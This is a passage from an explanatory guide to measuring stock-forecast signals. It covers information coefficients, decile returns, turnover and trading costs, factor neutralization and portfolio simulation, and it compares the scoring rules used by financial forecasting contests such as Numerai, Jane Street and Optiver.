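The slow signal's whole-period IC more than triples, although the signal predicts the twelfth month no better than the first. *Active Management and Understanding Analyst Forecasts* (Fickling, 2016) rates stock analysts by their ICs over 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. One analyst has an IC of 0.07 at 18 months, and Fickling suggests holding this analyst's picks for about that long. But a steady monthly IC of only 0.016 would produce the same figure. Month-by-month ICs would show whether the information lasts 18 months or runs out earlier.

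Large funds can't trade quickly, so they need signals that predict returns over longer periods. Numerai is a hedge fund that trades on forecasts from outside data scientists. The *Scoring* guide for its Signals contest gives the example of a signal that accurately predicts the next hour's return, which is of little use to a fund that needs 24 hours to build a position. Numerai's scores exclude the first two days of returns after each forecast and cover the next 20 or 60 trading days. Numerai moved payouts in its main contest to a 60-day target on 28 August 2026.

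### Returns by decile

The IC covers all the stocks, but most portfolios hold only those ranked near the top or bottom. On each date, the analyst therefore sorts the stocks by score into ten equal groups and computes each group's average return over the following month.

Signals with the same rank IC can have very different results at the ends of the list. Suppose seven stocks, A to G, return 12%, 2%, 1%, 0%, −1%, −2% and −9%. Three signals rank them as follows:

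| Signal | Ranking, best to worst | Rank IC | Return of top stock | Return of bottom stock | Long-short gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes | A, E, C, D, B, F, G | 0.68 | 12% | −9% | 21% |
| Middle | B, C, A, G, D, E, F | 0.68 | 2% | −2% | 4% |
| Losers | D, B, C, A, E, F, G | 0.68 | 0% | −9% | 9% |

The "Middle" signal ranks stocks B to F correctly but misplaces the best and worst stocks, which offer most of the potential profit. The "Losers" signal identifies the worst stock but not the best. A long-short investor would do better with "Losers" than with "Middle", while an investor who only buys the top stock would do better with "Middle".

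Analysts like to see returns fall steadily from the top group to the bottom, but a useful signal often doesn't produce this pattern. With 1,000 stocks, an IC of 0.03 and returns with a standard deviation of 10% a month, the fifth and sixth groups should differ by about 0.08% a month. After ten years of data, the standard error of that difference is 0.13%, so the two groups will often appear in the wrong order by chance.

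### Turnover and trading costs

Decile returns don't include trading costs. Suppose signal A earns 50 basis points (0.50%) a month with monthly turnover of 150%, while signal B earns 40 basis points with turnover of 40%. Turnover can exceed 100% because it counts both purchases and sales. If trading costs 20 basis points of the amount traded, A costs 1.5 × 20 = 30 basis points a month and B costs 0.4 × 20 = 8, so A earns 20 after costs and B earns 32.

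| Cost per unit traded | Signal A keeps | Signal B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points | 42.5 | 38 |
| 20 basis points | 20 | 32 |
| 40 basis points | −10 | 24 |

Signals A and B are equally good when trading costs are about 9 basis points. Large orders tend to push prices against the trader, which raises their costs, so a small fund might reasonably choose A and a large one B.

Numerai measures how quickly a signal changes by its "churn", which is 1 minus the rank correlation between old and new scores, after removing the effects of known factors. It averages churn over comparisons with up to five recent submissions. Since 3 October 2026, the Signals contest has reduced positive payouts based on this average.

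Churn is only a rough guide to trading. If the ranking changes from the "Extremes" signal's order to alphabetical order, A to G, the rank correlation is 0.68 and the churn is 0.32. But an investor who holds only the top stock and shorts only the bottom one doesn't need to trade, because only the middle of the ranking changes.

### Known risk factors

A signal can pass all of these tests and still be a copy of something the firm already uses. Suppose its scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with momentum scores, and that the two have ICs of $IC_s$ and $IC_m$. The part of the signal that is unrelated to momentum has an IC of

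$$\frac{IC_s-\rho\, IC_m}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

Suppose a new signal has an IC of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.8 with momentum. If momentum's IC is also 0.03, the part of the new signal that is uncorrelated with momentum has an IC of 0.01. If momentum's IC is 0.0375, that part has an IC of zero, and a fund that already trades momentum would gain nothing from the new signal.

Before scoring a signal in its Signals contest, Numerai removes known factors such as size, value and momentum, as well as country and sector effects, a step it calls neutralization. It warns that a simple combination of well-known signals will have almost nothing left. Participants can't fully check this beforehand, because Numerai doesn't give them all the factors it removes. Numerai also publishes a signal's IC against both raw and residual returns, which shows how much of the IC comes from common factors.

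### Testing a portfolio

The earlier tests assume that a fund can buy or short any stock. Suppose the fund wants to hold $5 million of a stock that trades $200,000 a day. If it limits itself to a tenth of daily trading to avoid moving the price, it will need 250 trading days, or about a year, to build the position, and a forecast for the next month will have expired long before then.

A fund can short a stock only if someone will lend it the shares. If 15 of signal B's 40 basis points come from shorting small companies whose shares nobody will lend, the signal earns only 25 before costs. With the same turnover, it earns 17 after costs, which is less than signal A's 20. Even when shares are available, a lending fee of 5% a year costs 42 basis points a month.

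The analyst therefore simulates the portfolio the fund would hold, with its position limits, lending fees and trading costs. Adjusting the signal after each disappointing simulation risks overfitting. Numerai warns that this happens quickly with repeated use of its historical tests, and advises using them only as a final check. *AlphaDiverse* applies the same principle by showing its AI agents results only from an earlier "inner" period. A new batch of signals must improve the average score over several parts of that period, and the score in most of those parts. The system then tests the final model once on later data.

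### Rating analysts and choosing fund managers

A firm that employs stock analysts can compare their forecasts with what happened. Fickling, who works for the financial data company FactSet, does this with ten years of forecasts by analysts identified by the names of US presidents. The analyst with the highest one-year IC, Martin Van Buren at 0.08, did worse than the consensus of outside analysts. Rutherford B. Hayes had an IC of 0.05, but the consensus IC for the same stocks was −0.06. Hayes may be more valuable to the firm, because the consensus is available without employing anyone. However, most analysts cover so few stocks that differences of a few hundredths could easily be luck.

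Chester A. Arthur had a low IC across all his ratings, but the stocks he rated "buy" had an attractive return for their risk. A long-only manager might follow his buy ratings and ignore the rest.

Fickling also counts how often each analyst's "buy" picks beat the benchmark. Hayes's picks beat it in 61% of the periods when it fell. But their average beta was 0.63, so if the market fell 5%, they would be expected to fall only about 3.2%, even if Hayes had no skill in choosing them. This should make the firm more cautious about crediting Hayes with the result.

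The size of the errors matters too. If an analyst forecasts a return of 5% and the stock gains 25%, the analyst got the direction right, but the manager probably bought too little.

Investors choosing an outside fund manager usually see only the fund's returns, so they can't compute an IC. CFA Institute calls the IR the best criterion for evaluating active managers. The IR also indicates how much active risk to take. If active returns are uncorrelated with the benchmark, the tracking error that gives the highest Sharpe ratio is

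$$\omega^* = \frac{IR}{SR_B}\,\sigma_B,$$

where $SR_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the benchmark's Sharpe ratio and volatility. With an IR of 0.3, a benchmark Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and a volatility of 16%, the best tracking error is 12%, and the Sharpe ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Few investors would take so much active risk in practice, since they can't be sure that the manager's true IR is 0.3.

### Reporting in automated signal search

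Recent papers on AI systems that search for trading signals usually report four forecast measures together: the IC, the rank IC and the ICIR of each. They then report portfolio results separately. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-ALPHA*, and Yi and colleagues both follow this convention for large Chinese companies. Some of their results show why one measure isn't enough:

| Study | Method | Rank IC | ICIR | Portfolio IR |
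|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CogAlpha, an AI signal-search system | 0.037 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Liu and colleagues | LightGBM, boosted trees | 0.029 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Yi and colleagues | GRU, a neural network | 0.057 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Yi and colleagues | R&D-Agent | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Yi and colleagues | AlphaSchema with company accounts | 0.049 | 0.24 | 1.09 |

LightGBM had a lower rank IC than CogAlpha but a higher IR, possibly because its IC was steadier. Steadiness can't explain R&D-Agent's high IR, because its IC was the least steady in the table. Across all eleven methods that Yi and colleagues tested, the correlation between rank IC and IR is about 0.37, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few methods. Liu and colleagues ran each method five times, and CogAlpha's IR had a standard deviation of 0.46 across the runs.

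Some reporting choices make results easier to trust. Liu and colleagues fix each signal's direction on the training data, which avoids the problem with Guo and colleagues' absolute ICs. They also measure returns from the next day's opening price. Yi and colleagues measure returns from one closing price to another, but an investor who needs the closing price to compute a signal may be unable to trade at that price. To avoid counting the same idea repeatedly, Liu and colleagues keep at most 40 signals and require the correlation between any two to be below 0.60 in absolute value.

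Neither study's main table includes turnover, so readers can't easily work out what the portfolios would earn at a different trading cost.

### Scoring rules in forecasting contests

The organisers of a forecasting contest must choose a scoring formula in advance. They don't always explain their choice, but it usually suits how they would use the forecasts.

Funds that buy some stocks and short others tend to score forecasts by how well they rank stocks. *Feature Engineering Methods on Multivariate Time-Series Data for Financial Data Science Competitions* (2023) explains that Numerai buys and shorts equal dollar amounts, so only relative returns matter. In December 2022, its Signals contest scored forecasts by their Spearman correlation with 20-day returns, after removing about 100 factors. CrunchDAO also asked for a ranking in the contest it ran for ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu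 Dhabi, and told participants that they didn't need to estimate exact values.

Numerai's main contest now uses a correlation that gives more weight to the ends of the list. Numerai's *Correlation (CORR)* guide says that hedge funds tend to trade only the stocks with the highest or lowest forecasts. The calculation converts forecasts to ranks and then to values $g_i$ from a normal distribution. It subtracts the average from the target to get $y_i$, and computes the Pearson correlation between

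$$\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1.5} \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{sign}(y_i)\,|y_i|^{1.5}.$$

The seven stocks have evenly spaced targets, from 3 for A to −3 for G. The "Extremes" signal scores 0.84, "Losers" 0.59 and "Middle" 0.55, although all three have the same rank IC.

Numerai's *Target Cyrus* announcement, which introduced this score, reported similar average results but much better consistency. But the comparison changed both the training target and the score, and the new target alone improved consistency under the old score, so the comparison can't show how much the new score helped.

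Numerai combines many people's forecasts, so it also pays for what each one adds to the combination. Its *Scoring* guide for the main contest sets payouts from 6 November 2026 at 8 times the neutralized correlation plus 32 times the neutralized contribution. The thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024* explains that Numerai's earlier contribution score doesn't emphasize the extremes, because it measures the improvement to the whole combined forecast.

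An investor who can't sell short ignores stocks below the top of a ranking, and so needs a score that focuses on the top. For this reason, AIcrowd's 2018 *IEEE Investment Ranking Challenge* used NDCG to score the top 20% of each team's ranking. Teams submitted six-month rankings of about 900 large companies, and the final score gave equal weight to NDCG and the Spearman correlation for the whole list.

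The Chinese fund Ubiquant scored its contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, by Pearson correlation. This suits a fund that will rescale the forecasts itself but wants large returns to count for more than they would in a ranking. *Embedding-based neural network for investment return prediction* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.152 for its network on the same data, against 0.137 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program.

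Some contests use scores closer to an investment result. In a contest by JPX, which runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange, participants ranked about 2,000 stocks daily. According to *Details of the JPX competition*, the score was a type of Sharpe ratio based on the difference in return between the top and bottom 200. The *MITSUI&CO. Commodity Prediction Challenge* used a Sharpe ratio of rank correlations, in effect a rank ICIR, which rewards consistency as well as accuracy. In Challenge Data's *Learning factors for stock market returns prediction* (2022), a contest by the fund QRT, participants tried to make the sum of forecast times return positive as often as possible. That sum is the profit from holding each stock in proportion to its forecast.

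The trading firm Jane Street chose R² to score a forecasting contest that ended in January 2025. Minimize Regret's *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* (2025) describes the score as an out-of-sample R² with zero as the benchmark and a weight for each observation. *ARTEMIS* (2026) uses the contest's data, which include the weights. According to Kaggle's *Jane Street Real-Time Market Data Forecasting*, the firm's models help it trade thousands of products a day. An automated system that compares each expected price move with the cost of trading needs forecasts of the right size, and R², unlike a correlation, penalizes errors in size.

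An earlier Jane Street contest asked participants whether to accept or reject each trade, so it scored profits instead. With $p_i$ as the profit on day $i$ and $n$ as the number of days, BulletTech (2021) gives the score as

$$u = \min(\max(t,0),6)\sum_i p_i, \qquad t = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}\sqrt{\frac{250}{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t$ is close to an annual Sharpe ratio. It is capped at 6, and beyond that, making profits smoother doesn't raise a participant's score.

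Optiver, a market maker, earns money by continuously offering to buy and sell at prices it sets, and it used MAE to score its "Trading at the Close" contest. Contestants forecast each stock's move over the next 60 seconds relative to an index, in basis points, according to *Predicting the Closing Cross Auction Results at the NASDAQ Stock Exchange* (Hettich, Bielefeld and colleagues, 2024). For a $50 stock, an error of 5 basis points is 2.5 cents. If the firm quotes prices 2 cents above and below an estimate that is 2.5 cents too high, it will offer to buy for half a cent more than the stock is worth. MAE measures such errors in price units without letting a few sudden jumps dominate. The scores were very close, with 5.465 in 83rd place and 5.556 in 2,445th (CLIST, *Standings Optiver*, 2024).

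Optiver scored an earlier contest on volatility forecasts by root mean squared percentage error, which divides each error by the actual volatility before squaring it (BulletTech, 2021). Forecasting 0.2% when actual volatility is 0.1% is therefore a 100% error, while forecasting 2.1% when it is 2.0% is a 5% error. Optiver uses volatility forecasts to price options, according to HeroX, and the same absolute error matters more when volatility is low.

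### From purpose to measure

The same model may need different measures for different tasks. In *Unicorn*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) judge their forecasting model by IC and rank IC on stocks, but by MSE and MAE on data such as road traffic and electricity use. DLinear, a simple model used for comparison, had an MSE only 17% higher than their model's on electricity use, but an IC of −0.027 on Chinese stocks.

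| Purpose | Main measure | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking stocks to buy and short | Rank IC and its ICIR | Returns of the top and bottom groups, turnover |
| Ranking stocks to buy only | Return of the top group against the benchmark | NDCG for the top of the list, turnover |
| Sizing positions | Out-of-sample R² and calibration slope | Pearson IC, errors weighted by portfolio risk |
| Timing a market | Appraisal ratio against a constant holding | R² against the historical average |
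| Setting prices | MAE or RMSE in price units | Average error, percentage errors for volatility |

A long-short investor who uses forecasts to size positions should compute R² after subtracting each date's averages, while an investor who also adjusts total stock holdings should leave the averages in.

Market timing involves only one asset, so there is no cross-sectional IC. The investor should instead compare the strategy, after costs, with a constant holding of that asset. In the *Hull Tactical* contest, participants try to beat the S&P 500 while keeping volatility to no more than 120% of the index's, which limits how much they can gain by borrowing to buy more of the index.

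Someone who sets prices can't ignore an error shared by every forecast. If all of a market maker's estimates are 3 basis points too high, the firm will tend to buy too much of everything, which exposes it to losses if the market falls.
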